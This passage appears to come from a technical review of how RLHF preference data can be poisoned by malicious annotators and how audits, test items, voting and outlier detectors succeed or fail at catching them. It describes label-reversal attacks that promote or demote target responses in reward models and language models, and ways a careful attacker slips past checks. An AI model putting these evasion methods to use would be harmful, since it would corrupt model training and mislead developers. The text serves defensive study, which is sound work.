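Here ε is the permitted loss in the average quality of the selected items. Neither number grows with the size of the project, so an organiser can oversee a million raters with the same effort as a thousand. But the numbers can still be large. If 80% of raters are reliable, the goal is to select the best tenth of the items, ε is 0.1 and the unknown constants are set to 1, each rater would have to give about 195,000 ratings and the organiser about 4,800. Halving the share of reliable raters would multiply the number of ratings needed from each rater by eight.

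Steinhardt and colleagues think the bound on the raters' work is probably too pessimistic, and they suggest that a bound of about 220 ratings, by the same calculation, may be possible. They show that the organiser's share of the work is close to the minimum, at least when reliable raters are no more common than good items.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about reliable raters. Their errors must be independent, and when the organiser thinks one item is much better than another, the raters must tend to agree. They may be harsher or more lenient than the organiser, but they can't have a different ranking. Steinhardt and colleagues say it is unclear whether raters who fail the second assumption should be called reliable.

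That is sensible for a question with a right answer, but for preferences it makes sincere dissenters unreliable by definition. An organiser who rates some of the vaccination responses and prefers information will recover the views of the eighty annotators, while one who prefers refusals will recover the views of the twenty. The ratings decide between the two groups, but they show who agrees with the organiser, not who is lying. The guarantee also covers only average quality. With a permitted loss of 0.1, attackers could completely ruin 1% of the selected items and lower the average by only 0.01, so the guarantee does not rule out a narrow attack.

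### Detecting collusion from patterns of agreement

Much of the research on crowdsourced labels starts from a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In this model, each item belongs to one of K classes, and each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each answer for each true class. Given the true class, annotators err independently. For preference labels, K is 2, and the true class is whichever response is better.

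An organiser who knew each annotator's confusion matrix could weight their votes by accuracy. With two equally common classes, a vote from someone who is right 90% of the time has a weight of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. A vote from someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one 90% annotator slightly outweighs five 60% annotators. An annotator who is wrong 90% of the time has a weight of −2.2 and is as useful as one who is right 90% of the time, because the organiser can reverse their votes. In practice, the organiser has to estimate both the matrices and the true classes by alternating between them, much as Huang and colleagues' method does for preference labels.

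The crudest attack, lying about everything, is therefore easy to neutralise as long as most annotators are honest. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, look for attackers who collude and lie about only some items. They start from the rate at which two honest annotators, m and m′, should give the same answer under the model:

$$\sigma_{m,m'} = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \pi_c \sum_{k=1}^{K} h_{m,k,c}\, h_{m',k,c}$$

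Here π_c is the share of items in class c, and h_{m,k,c} is the probability that annotator m answers k when the truth is c. Each annotator contributes K² numbers, and these determine all the agreement rates. With two classes, a table of agreement rates among hundreds of honest annotators contains at most four independent patterns.

The method needs more than K² honest annotators with distinct behavior, where K is the number of classes, because the pattern does not show with fewer. That means at least five for two classes and ten for three. With M annotators in total, the method can in principle handle up to M − K² attackers, which may be far more than half of the annotators.

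Attackers depart from the model by coordinating. Traganitis and Giannakis assume that attackers see the items but not the honest annotators' answers. An attacker's agreement with each honest annotator then still fits the model, but attackers agree with one another more often than their individual accuracy would predict. Their algorithm estimates the agreement table, separates out isolated irregularities, and sorts the annotators into two clusters, but it can't tell which cluster is honest. To identify the honest cluster, the organiser must either know one trustworthy annotator or assume that most annotators are honest. Knowing one trustworthy annotator is more useful because it works even when attackers are the majority.

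Because the method relies on coordination between attackers, it can't detect a lone attacker whose lies depend only on the items. Such an attacker's agreement rate with every honest annotator fits the honest pattern, and they have no accomplices to agree with suspiciously often, so they look like a less accurate annotator.

Traganitis and Giannakis simulated 60 annotators who each labeled about a fifth of 5,000 items in three classes. Some colluding attackers gave the same wrong answers on a chosen share of the items and correct answers on the rest. The algorithm found them almost perfectly as the number of attackers or the share of corrupted items varied. More careful attackers gave the same wrong answers on their chosen items but made ordinary, independent mistakes elsewhere. When 30% of annotators were attackers of this kind and they corrupted only a small share of the items, the algorithm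 put everyone in one cluster and detected no attack.

The researchers also added simulated attackers, who corrupted either 50% or 90% of the items, to six real crowdsourcing datasets. The algorithm recovered the true classes more accurately than its competitors for most proportions of attackers, though on some datasets its accuracy dipped when the proportion was 10%. An attacker interested in vaccines would corrupt far fewer than half of the items, so the most plausible attack on preference data falls in the range where the method failed.

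### Sincere annotators who look like colluders

Dawid and Skene's independence assumption is plausible if annotators share a goal and make unrelated mistakes, but shared tastes violate it. Suppose two sincere annotators who don't know each other share an unusual dislike of long answers. On half of the items, this taste makes no difference, and each chooses the majority's response with probability 0.9. On the other half, it leads them to disagree with the majority, and each chooses the majority's response with probability 0.1. Within each half, they choose independently.

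If the model takes the majority's response as the true answer, each annotator is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Two independent guessers would agree on 50% of the items. These two agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), whichever kind of item it is. To get the correlation, score a choice of the majority's response as +1 and any other choice as −1. The average score is +0.8 on one half of the items and −0.8 on the other, so

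$$\text{correlation} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.8)^2 = 0.64$$

The overall average is 0 and the variance is 1, so no further adjustment is needed. The model predicts zero correlation between errors, so a correlation of 0.64 between strangers looks like strong evidence of collusion. A group with this taste would closely resemble the careful attackers in Traganitis and Giannakis's simulations.

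Preference data is likely to include sincere minorities whose tastes consistently differ from the majority's. Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreement to matters such as length, format and refusals, and people's tastes in these carry over from one prompt to the next. Having a trusted annotator doesn't protect a sincere minority from suspicion, because the algorithm treats whichever cluster contains that person as honest. If the trusted annotator likes long answers, the algorithm puts everyone who consistently prefers short ones in the suspect cluster.

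A developer could instead use a larger model in which each annotator's accuracy varies by kind of item. Within each kind, the two annotators' choices are independent, so they no longer appear to collude. But attackers who lied independently about one kind of item, at a steady rate, would also fit this model. Any model that fits the sincere minority in the vaccination example also fits attackers who imitate them, since both groups produce the same labels.

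### How a reward model combines conflicting preferences

Most developers train a single reward model on everyone's labels without looking for groups. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when hidden context, such as an annotator's values, affects the labels, a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can assign any score to any response, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

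One of their examples shows how this differs from ordinary averaging. Three responses have these values for different annotators:

| Response | Value to annotators | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of them, 0 for the other 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 for 90% of them, 1 for the other 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

The 10% who value b at 1 are among those who value a at 0. Response a beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and b beats c in 90%. The Borda count of b is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, where the 0.5 is for b against itself. So the reward model puts b first, even though most annotators prefer a and a's average value is more than twice b's.

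Solving for the scores puts b about 0.15 ahead of a, so the model predicts that 46% of annotators will choose a over b, when 60% actually do. A detector that looks for labels to which the reward model assigns low probability would rate the majority's honest votes for a as more suspicious than the votes for b. The model can therefore fit the labels poorly even when no annotator is malicious or careless.

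Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that the Borda count gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, those who love a honestly prefer b to c. If some of them falsely chose c over b, they would lower b's Borda count without changing a's. Once just over 10% of all annotators did this, a would overtake b. None of the false labels would involve a, the response they were meant to promote. The recorded vote between b and c would shift from 90–10 to about 80–20, which looks like ordinary disagreement. These labels are malicious because they are meant to change the model, but the annotators who give them sincerely prefer a and may be honest in every other comparison.

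Another proof in the same work compares two cases in which annotators make the same choices. Response a is worth 0 to everyone in both cases. In the first, response b is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the other half. In the second, b is worth 1 to half and −3 to the other half. Annotators split evenly between a and b in both cases, yet the average value of b is 1 in the first and −1 in the second. No method can recover the right ranking from the choices alone, because they don't record how strongly people feel. Numerical ratings of value would reveal the right ranking if annotators could give them reliably. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when hidden context affects all responses alike, as random slips of attention might, the reward model does rank responses by average value.

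*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the Borda result to DPO and shows that the outcome depends on which alternatives appear in the data. In one example, two equally large groups of users assign values to three responses. The average value is 4.5 for the first response and 5 for the second. When the third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, DPO switches from preferring the second response to preferring the first, even though the users' values stay the same. A shift in a model's ranking after a new batch of data is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless the mix of responses stayed the same.

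Shirali and colleagues also examine how much information about annotators is needed to correct this. Pairing each label with another from the same user allows an approximate correction toward the average value. Feedback on every item from every type of user allows an exact correction, given enough data, but their training loss uses only the items on which all types agree. They prove that no direct method of this kind can use the remaining items and still converge to the right answer as the data grows. Attackers who passed as a type of user would influence the average, and under the exact method they could also remove an item from training by disagreeing with the other types about it.

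### What a range of scores reveals

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of scores, as Zhang and colleagues' reward models do. In one version, the model estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response. When an annotator prefers a to b, training minimises

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

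where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A response that divides people gets a large σ, and it keeps it however much data the developer adds.

The method also yields r², the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between responses. The rest comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in Anthropic's data. They had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons under the opposite objective, so that models could not infer the objective from the prompt. The r² was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness labels, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for one trained on the mixture without information about which objective each label followed. For a second version of the method, which spreads each response's score over ten fixed values, the corresponding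 figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

The drop shows that something unrecorded affects the labels, but it would look similar whether the cause was two groups of sincere annotators or a group of attackers. Some variation remains unexplained even with a single objective, so no particular value of r² signals an attack. A developer can use r² to decide where to look, and reading the responses with the widest ranges might uncover a confusing instruction or an unexpected subject. To learn who caused the spread and why, the developer needs information about the annotators.

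The ranges can also make training more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom of its range, the ten-value model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 13.4% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. But an attacker could exploit this caution to stop the model from discussing a topic such as vaccines. They would only have to make informative answers controversial, which would lower the bottom of those answers' ranges.

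A range for each response also doesn't show whether the same people cause the spread from one response to the next. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, call this missing information persistent annotator identity. Suppose half of the annotators like response A and half dislike it, and the same is true of response B. The ranges are identical whether one group likes both responses or each group likes only one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues consider this omission a minor problem for chatbots, where training treats each response separately, and a serious one for tasks with many steps. It matters for detection in both cases, because in a coordinated campaign the same people dissent repeatedly.

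Their alternative learns a set of reward functions, each of which fits a different group's preferences, without data on who belongs to which group. It goes through the recorded preferences in random order and, at each one, discards the candidate reward functions that disagree with it, unless that would discard all of them. Different orders favor different groups, so repeating the process produces a varied set. The supporting theorem assumes labels without noise. Attackers who voted consistently would probably get their own reward function, and the method would not distinguish it from one that represents a sincere minority.

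## Checking annotators with audits, repeated questions and test items

To check annotators, a developer can have an expert label some of the same pairs, show annotators some pairs twice, and mix in questions with known answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists agreement measures and known-answer questions among the usual ways to estimate annotation quality, but notes that preferences often have no true answer to check against. These checks can work well against carelessness but are much less effective against malice, because a malicious annotator may be very careful.

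### A model of careless work

Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator either attends to a pair of responses or guesses. They describe each annotator by a single number, η, the share of pairs the annotator attends to. On those pairs, the annotator chooses the first response with probability p, the share of the whole population that prefers it. Because an annotator's η is the same for every pair, the model can't represent someone who judges code carefully but poetry carelessly. It also leaves out bad intentions, which Liu and colleagues say they do not assume.

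The developer wants to know η but sees only choices. Suppose an expert labels some of the same pairs and counts how often the annotator agrees. The expected agreement rate is

$$\frac{1+\bar{c}\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{the average of } 4\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(p_e-\tfrac12\right)$$

where p_e is the probability that the expert chooses the first response. The quantity c̄ measures how strongly the population and the expert lean the same way. If every pair has an answer that everyone sees, c̄ is 1. If honest opinion is evenly split on every pair, c̄ is 0 and the audit is useless, since careful work and coin flips both match the expert half the time.

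Preference data can sit uncomfortably near the useless end. When 72% of people prefer one response and the expert is a typical member of the same population, c̄ is about 0.2. An annotator who attends to everything then agrees with the expert on 60% of pairs, close to the 61% agreement on harmlessness in BeaverTails. One who guesses on a fifth of the pairs (η = 0.8) agrees on 58%. If a₁ and a₀ are the two agreement rates, the number of labels needed to tell these people apart, with a 5% chance of error each way, is roughly

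$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left(\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}+\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)}\right)}{a_1-a_0}\right)^2$$

For 60% and 58%, that comes to about 6,500 labels per annotator. The expert could do better by always choosing the response that most people prefer, regardless of personal taste. That raises c̄ to about 0.45 and cuts the requirement to about 1,100 labels, but it assumes that the expert knows what most people prefer.

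### Even an ideal audit is expensive

How few labels could any audit manage with? Liu and colleagues answer this for an auditor who knows the exact value of p for every pair, which is more than any human expert knows. They prove that the chance of passing a careless annotator plus the chance of failing a careful one is at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{-nD}$$

Here n is the number of labels the auditor inspects, and D (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how different the two annotators' labels look on an average pair. When most pairs are close calls, D is very small and n must be large.

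Liu and colleagues calculated this bound for four datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, it takes between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reduce the combined error to a reasonable level. On Skywork, a curated dataset in which most preferences are clear, it takes far fewer. They imagine an annotator who produces 1,000 labels a week and a company that reviews everyone weekly. The company would have to inspect a few hundred labels per person per week. If it could afford that many expert hours, it could have the experts do the annotation instead, though it would then need some way to check them.

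Because these figures come from a lower bound, a real audit would need more labels. If every pair splits 72–28, for example, the bound allows a combined error of 10% after about 330 labels, but the best possible test needs the 1,100 calculated above to reach it. The datasets may also make the task look harder than it is. For PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, Liu and colleagues estimated p with reward models and adjusted the estimates to match the recorded choices, so any careless choices in the record pull the estimates toward 50%. For UltraFeedback they used GPT-4's scores, so p there doesn't measure human choices. The range of 100 to 500 is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

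A second problem with this kind of audit, which more labels don't solve, is that it measures agreement with a particular expert. Suppose the annotator and the expert have opposite tastes in length, so that c̄ is −0.2 on the pairs the expert inspects. With full attention, the annotator agrees with the expert on 40% of them. Guessing on a fifth of the pairs would raise agreement to 42%, making the annotator look slightly better.

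Companies have differed over whether to select annotators by agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's 2022 project, which did, with Anthropic's work that year. Anthropic chose crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and banned only a few people for very poor data. That policy avoids excluding honest dissenters, but it would also have let in any attacker who could hold an interesting conversation.

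### Asking the same person twice

Liu and colleagues propose using the annotator as the expert. The developer gives the annotator some pairs twice and counts how often the two answers match. The expected rate is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

The new symbol, δ, accounts for honest annotators who change their minds. An attentive annotator answers a fraction δ/2 of the repeated pairs differently the second time. The formula doesn't depend on what other people prefer, so close calls cause no problem as long as each annotator answers them consistently.

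With δ = 0.1, an annotator who attends to everything matches their own earlier answers 95% of the time, and one with η = 0.8 matches them 86% of the time. By the same calculation, telling them apart takes about 110 repeated pairs, compared with 6,500 audited ones. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, repeated questions often did better than the theoretical limit for expert audits. The advantage was clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where most pairs are close calls.

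All of this depends on δ being small, which Liu and colleagues assume but do not measure. They use 0.02 in their main calculations about pay and try values up to 0.20. The available measurements suggest a larger δ. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators who repeated comparisons chose the same side only 68% of the time. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% of the time if they had called it "slightly better". A second answer of "about the same" counted as a change, so a forced choice would probably have given somewhat higher figures. Taken at face value, 68% from fully attentive annotators means δ = 0.64. The developer would then need about 1,900 repeated pairs per annotator, which is fewer than an ordinary expert audit requires but more than an audit by someone who knows the popular answers.

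The same 68% would also come from people who attended to only 40% of the pairs and had a δ of 0.1. Repeated questions measure only the product η(1 − δ), so a developer who guesses δ too low will mistake indecision for laziness. Attentive annotators can still be inconsistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When the two responses were identical, they gave the top rating 46 times out of 48, so they were evidently reading. But when they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, they gave exactly the same overall rating in only 16 of 24 cases. The sample is small, and matching exactly on a five-point scale is harder than choosing the same side twice.

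The delay between the two showings is hard to choose because annotators may remember their answers after a short delay, while their standards may drift over a long one for reasons unrelated to effort. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) adds that retesting takes time and money and can itself lead to carelessness, distraction and laxer standards as annotators tire.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives another reason not to read much into a changed answer. It used a method from psychology in which people choose an option and are then shown the one they rejected as if they had picked it. Fifty annotators from Prolific each saw four such swaps while comparing AI responses, and 39 of them objected to none. Some justified the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice without appearing to notice the swap. An honest annotator who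 doesn't notice a reversed choice could easily choose differently when asked the same question a few days later.

Dismissing people who fail repeated questions could also change the results. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm judgment on some prompts.

### A careful attacker passes

Both tests estimate η, and an attacker can have an η of 1. An attacker might label 1,000 pairs, answering 990 honestly and carefully and reversing ten on one subject. If the developer repeats 100 pairs, about one of the ten will be among them, and the attacker only has to remember which side to favor to give the same answer again. Because it is easier to repeat an answer based on a fixed aim than one based on taste, the attacker may well be more consistent on that subject than honest annotators.

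An expert audit of 100 randomly chosen labels does little better. At 60% agreement, an honest and attentive annotator disagrees with the expert on about 40 labels, and that number varies by about five by chance. The sample contains on average one of the attacker's ten false labels, which adds at most about one disagreement to the 40. Roughly a third of such audits include none of the ten. Auditing all 1,000 labels would not help either, because the false labels could add at most ten disagreements to an expected 400, and that total varies by about 15 by chance.

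An auditor who knew which subject the attacker had targeted would have a better chance. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 pairs concern that subject and the expert labels all 50. An honest annotator would disagree with the expert on about 20. Ten false labels could raise that to 30, a level that a typical honest annotator would reach only about 0.3% of the time. But the developer seldom knows the subject in advance. Checking 1,000 annotators on 20 subjects each takes 20,000 comparisons, and at that rate chance alone would produce nearly 70 false alarms. Annotators who sincerely disagree with the expert about the subject would cause more. Their labels may be identical to the attacker's, in which case no amount of auditing can distinguish them.

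Tying pay to the results of these checks does little to stop a careful attacker. Liu and colleagues also analyze how a company should set such pay. Under their assumptions, the loss from being unable to observe effort directly shrinks in proportion to 1/n if pay rises steadily with the agreement rate on n checked labels, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) if the annotator gets a single bonus for passing a threshold. Either scheme may persuade a bored worker to read more closely, but an attacker who reads closely already collects the full bonus, while an honest annotator who changed their mind loses money.

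### Test items with known answers

A test item, or golden question, is a pair for which the developer already knows the right choice. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the answer should be nearly certain, because even a careful annotator can get a close call wrong. They also argue that test items should look like the rest of the work, because annotators who recognize them may be careful only on those items.

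Test items are very efficient when every attentive person gets them right. An annotator with η = 0.8 answers 90% of such items correctly and so has a 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 29 items, while a careful annotator would make none. These items are also fairly unlikely to wrongly flag people with unusual tastes, because the answers don't depend on taste.

The researchers found these items with little effort by running a reward model over the unlabeled pairs and keeping those where its predicted preference was furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's prediction matched the recorded preference more than 90% of the time among the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions. They suggest having experts review the candidates before use.

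They then tested whether it matters that people can recognize a check. They recruited 90 annotators on Prolific and asked each to choose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half of the annotators, the checks looked like any other pair. For the other half, the same two pairs carried a sentence announcing an attention check and naming the response to select. Everyone knew that a bonus depended on the checks. The researchers measured quality by accuracy on the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers:

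| Type of check | Accuracy of those who passed both checks | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The hidden checks separated the groups better, as expected, but with only 45 people per version and seven ordinary questions each, the four-point difference between the gaps could be chance. Two checks are also a weak screen, since someone who guesses on everything passes both a quarter of the time. In one published example of the announced checks, the task was to choose the safer response, but the sentence told annotators to select one that explains how to make a former partner feel bad on social media. Anyone who skipped the sentence and judged the responses properly would have failed.

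For real projects, the researchers recommend between a few tens and a hundred test items. They cite 2018 work by Checco and colleagues showing that a system with too few is open to attack. Annotators who compare notes can spot a pair that keeps coming back, after which it tests only whether they have heard about it. Even annotators who don't compare notes may recognize a test item, because a pair with an obvious answer stands out among close calls, however ordinary its format. An attacker could also reverse the developer's own selection method by running a public reward model over the pairs and answering honestly wherever the model's confidence was high.

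Test items must have answers that nearly everyone accepts, but the attacks that are hardest to detect target questions on which honest people disagree. An attacker who gives false labels only on contested pairs will therefore pass the test items without having to recognize them.

The developer can narrow this gap by writing clear-cut test items about sensitive subjects, such as a pair in which one response about vaccines contains a plain factual error. If five of the 50 pairs on a subject are test items and an attacker reverses ten of the 50 at random, the chance of reversing at least one test item is about 69%. An attacker who fears being caught this way has to label the clear pairs correctly, which limits the damage. One wrong answer would still be poor grounds for an accusation, since honest annotators also make mistakes.

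Large projects combine several checks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected a large preference dataset using attention tests, an audit of a random sample of over 1,000 conversations, and, in the main phase, a required written reason for 28% of the choices. The researchers removed more than 350 annotators who repeatedly failed. Some had shown what the paper calls adversarial behavior, such as pasting the same feedback repeatedly or apparently having an AI tool write it. These are ways to avoid work and don't suggest an intent to change the model. Someone with that intent could write a good reason for each false label, since the swapped choices described earlier show that people can produce reasons even for choices they never made.

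### Planted mistakes in AI-assisted work

Annotators increasingly just confirm or correct an AI system's suggestions. Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that ordinary test items are less effective in this setting. If the AI is right 99% of the time, an annotator who accepts every suggestion also gets 99% of the test items right.

In the simplest example from Yin and colleagues, an annotator who puts in effort e (from 0 to 1) catches an AI mistake with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2. Suppose the annotator earns R for each correct answer and the AI is wrong with probability r. Extra effort raises expected pay at a rate of rR and personal cost at a rate of e, so a self-interested annotator chooses e = rR. To get an effort of 0.8, the company has to pay 16 per correct answer when the AI errs 5% of the time and 80 when it errs 1% of the time, although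 the effort costs the annotator only 0.32. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for test items, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI improves.

Their solution is to deliberately show a wrong suggestion on a random share ρ of tasks, called sentinels, and pay the annotator a bonus b for correcting it. Effort then depends on ρb rather than on how often the AI fails by itself. With 5% sentinels and a bonus of 16, a risk-neutral annotator again chooses an effort of 0.8, and bonuses cost an average of 0.64 per task.

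Annotators must not be able to tell sentinels from ordinary tasks. The company can make sentinels by altering good suggestions, which is easy to do in bulk but may produce errors unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse real mistakes that earlier annotators corrected, which look natural but are in limited supply. Yin and colleagues argue that the only general way to identify either kind is to check whether the suggestion is right, which is the work the company wanted done. Their evidence is theoretical and relies on simulated annotators who respond to pay exactly as the equations specify.

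Sentinels need a correct answer that the company knows in advance, so for preference labels they share the limits of other test items. They are useful when an AI suggestion contains a checkable error, but not when it is a judgment about tone or caution, because honest annotators would not all agree that a planted mistake was wrong. They also miss an attacker who checks each suggestion before deciding what to do with it, since that attacker will earn every bonus.

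### Most accusations would be false

Even if some combination of these checks did detect malice, most of the annotators it flags could still be honest. Suppose 10 of a project's 1,000 annotators are malicious, and the test flags 90% of them but also 5% of the honest annotators. It then flags nine attackers and about 50 of the 990 honest annotators (990 × 0.05 = 49.5), so only about 15% of the annotators it flags are malicious.

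For even half of the accusations to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%. Accusing only annotators who also fail a second test could achieve this if the two tests' errors were independent. About eight attackers and two or three honest annotators would then be accused. But honest people seldom fail such tests purely by bad luck. If half of the 50 honest annotators who failed the first test were sincere dissenters who would fail the second for the same reason, about 26 honest annotators would still be accused, along with the eight attackers.

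The developer can afford to have someone read the labels of the 59 people who failed. Dismissing all 59 would take work away from about 50 honest people and remove about 6% of the project's labels, probably including a disproportionate share of minority opinions. Raising the threshold until hardly any honest person fails would be kinder, but a patient attacker would hardly ever fail either.

### Several votes on each pair

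A developer who can't identify attackers may still be able to outvote them. Suppose 6% of annotators are malicious, five randomly chosen annotators label each pair, and the developer trains on the majority label. At least one attacker labels about 27% of the pairs, but three or more attackers label only about 0.2%. Majority voting therefore gives strong protection on questions with clear answers, and unlike the tests above, it doesn't involve accusing anyone.

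The 0.2% is the chance that attackers form a majority by themselves, which they rarely need to do because honest votes can supply the rest. When honest opinion is evenly split, the other four votes divide two against two in six of the 16 equally likely arrangements, so a single malicious vote decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. The table shows the chance that the attacker's chosen response wins a five-person vote.

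| Honest annotators who prefer the attacker's choice | It wins with no attackers | It wins with one attacker | It wins with two attackers | A single attacker's vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 69% | 88% | 37.5% |
| 27% | 13% | 30% | 61% | 23% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 5% | 27% | 5% |

Close calls are common in preference data. In MultiPref, for instance, annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs. An attacker who cares about a contested subject will find many close calls on that subject.

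When honest annotators are evenly split on a pair, majority voting can strengthen the attack. If 6% of annotators are malicious, the attackers' response gets 53% of individual votes but wins 55.6% of five-person majorities. A reward model trained on every vote separately learns a score difference of about 0.12 in the attackers' favor, while one trained on majority verdicts learns about 0.23. Larger panels increase the effect because a small lead in individual votes produces a majority more reliably. With 25 annotators per pair, the attackers' response would win about 62% of the time.

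These figures assume that the platform assigns annotators at random. If people can choose their own tasks, a few attackers can all label the pairs they care about, and three of them on the same pair are enough to decide its label. Collecting five votes per pair also means that a fixed budget covers only a fifth as many pairs, and the extra votes help most on clear questions, where they were least likely to be needed.

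## Outlier detectors tested on poisoned preference data

An outlier detector checks the finished dataset, unlike audits and test items, which check annotators. It gives every label a suspicion score, and the developer removes the labels with the highest scores before training. Researchers test detectors by reversing some of the labels in a dataset they regard as clean, running the detector, and training a model on the remaining labels. They know which labels are malicious, so they can measure the detector's accuracy, which no developer can do. The detectors have mostly done badly, even in experiments that make little allowance for honest disagreement.

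### What a few reversed labels achieved

Wu and colleagues ran the widest set of tests, covering four domains. In each, they reversed a small share of the labels to raise a target item's score (promotion) or lower it (demotion). They chose difficult targets, promoting the item that a clean reward model scored lowest and demoting the one it scored highest. The success rate is the share of other items that the target outscores after promotion or scores below after demotion.

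| Domain | What the pairs contain | Where the labels come from | Success without any defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model safety | Answers to risky questions | Human judgements of harmlessness | 100% for promotion and demotion, 0.3% of labels reversed |
| Simulated robots (MuJoCo) | Short sequences of movements | The simulator's own score | Promotion at 10%: about 90% for one robot, just over 50% for two others |
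| Atari games | Short stretches of play, as images | The game's score | Promotion at 5%: nearly 50% at best |
| Amazon recommendations | Customer comments on household goods | The customers' ratings | 100% for promotion and demotion at 5% |

In all four domains, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs fell only slightly, so a developer monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Vulnerability varied a lot even within a domain. On one robot, demotion succeeded almost every time with 1% of labels reversed, while on another, promotion succeeded just over 50% of the time with 10% reversed. Vulnerability also depended on the reward model's design. In the Amazon test, defeating a simple linear model took 10% malicious labels, compared with 5% for a neural network.

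The safety test used LLaMA-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023, and a dataset of about 30,000 pairs, so reversing 0.3% of the labels means reversing about 90. Wu and colleagues then used poisoned reward models to train language models with RLHF, this time with a randomly chosen target response. Without an attack, the trained model chose that response less than 1% of the time. It did so 93% of the time with 1% of labels reversed, 93.5% with 3%, and 99% with 5%.

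These figures are alarming, but they measure only whether the one response the attacker wanted to promote outscored the alternatives. A 100% success rate doesn't mean that the model became harmful in general. The dataset also made the attack easier because its pairs draw on a limited set of prompts and responses. Many pairs contain nearly identical texts, so what the reward model learns from one label carries over to others. Wu and colleagues name this as a key reason for the result. An attack on a dataset with more varied responses might well need a larger share of malicious labels. Because the language-model test took so much computing, they ran it only once, compared with five runs for each of the other domains.

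### What each defence computes

Wu and colleagues tested four existing defences designed for ordinary classification, where a label indicates what is in a picture or whether a message is spam. All four use only the texts and the recorded choices, so they can succeed only if the attacker's labels are unusual as a group.

**Spectral outlier detection**, which Tran, Li and Madry proposed in 2018, looks for a cluster of examples that all deviate from the average in the same direction. For text, Wu and colleagues represented each response as an embedding (a list of numbers that captures roughly what a text is about) and joined the two embeddings of a pair, always putting the chosen response first. The method then works as follows:

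1. It subtracts the average of all the vectors from each one.
2. It finds the direction v along which the vectors vary most.
3. It scores each label by how far its vector lies from the average along that direction, and the developer removes the labels with the highest scores.

$$s_i = \big((x_i-\bar{x})\cdot v\big)^2$$

This finds malicious labels only if they are the main thing that varies in the data. Suppose they make up a share q of the labels, their average vector lies a distance Δ from the honest average, and both groups have the same spread σ in that direction. The total variance in that direction is then

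$$\sigma^2 + q(1-q)\Delta^2$$

In real text, some other property will usually vary more. Suppose honest labels have a standard deviation of 1 in the direction that separates the two groups and 3 in an unrelated direction, such as length. The malicious group then determines v only if q(1 − q)Δ² exceeds 8. This requires the two averages to lie 13 standard deviations apart if 5% of the labels are malicious, and 52 apart if 0.3% are. If the averages are closer than that, the method removes pairs with an unusual difference in length, whoever labeled them.

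Reversing a label is unlikely to produce a gap like that, because it adds no new text. It only swaps the two halves of the vector, and the result looks like any other pair in which that response won.

**Removal of high-loss labels** uses the training loss, which is large when a label contradicts the model's prediction. The developer trains a reward model on all the data, discards the labels with the largest loss, and trains a second model on the rest. Wu and colleagues discarded 1.5 times as many labels as the attacker had reversed. A real developer would not know how many labels had been reversed. Even with a perfect ranking, discarding that many would have removed one honest label for every two malicious ones.

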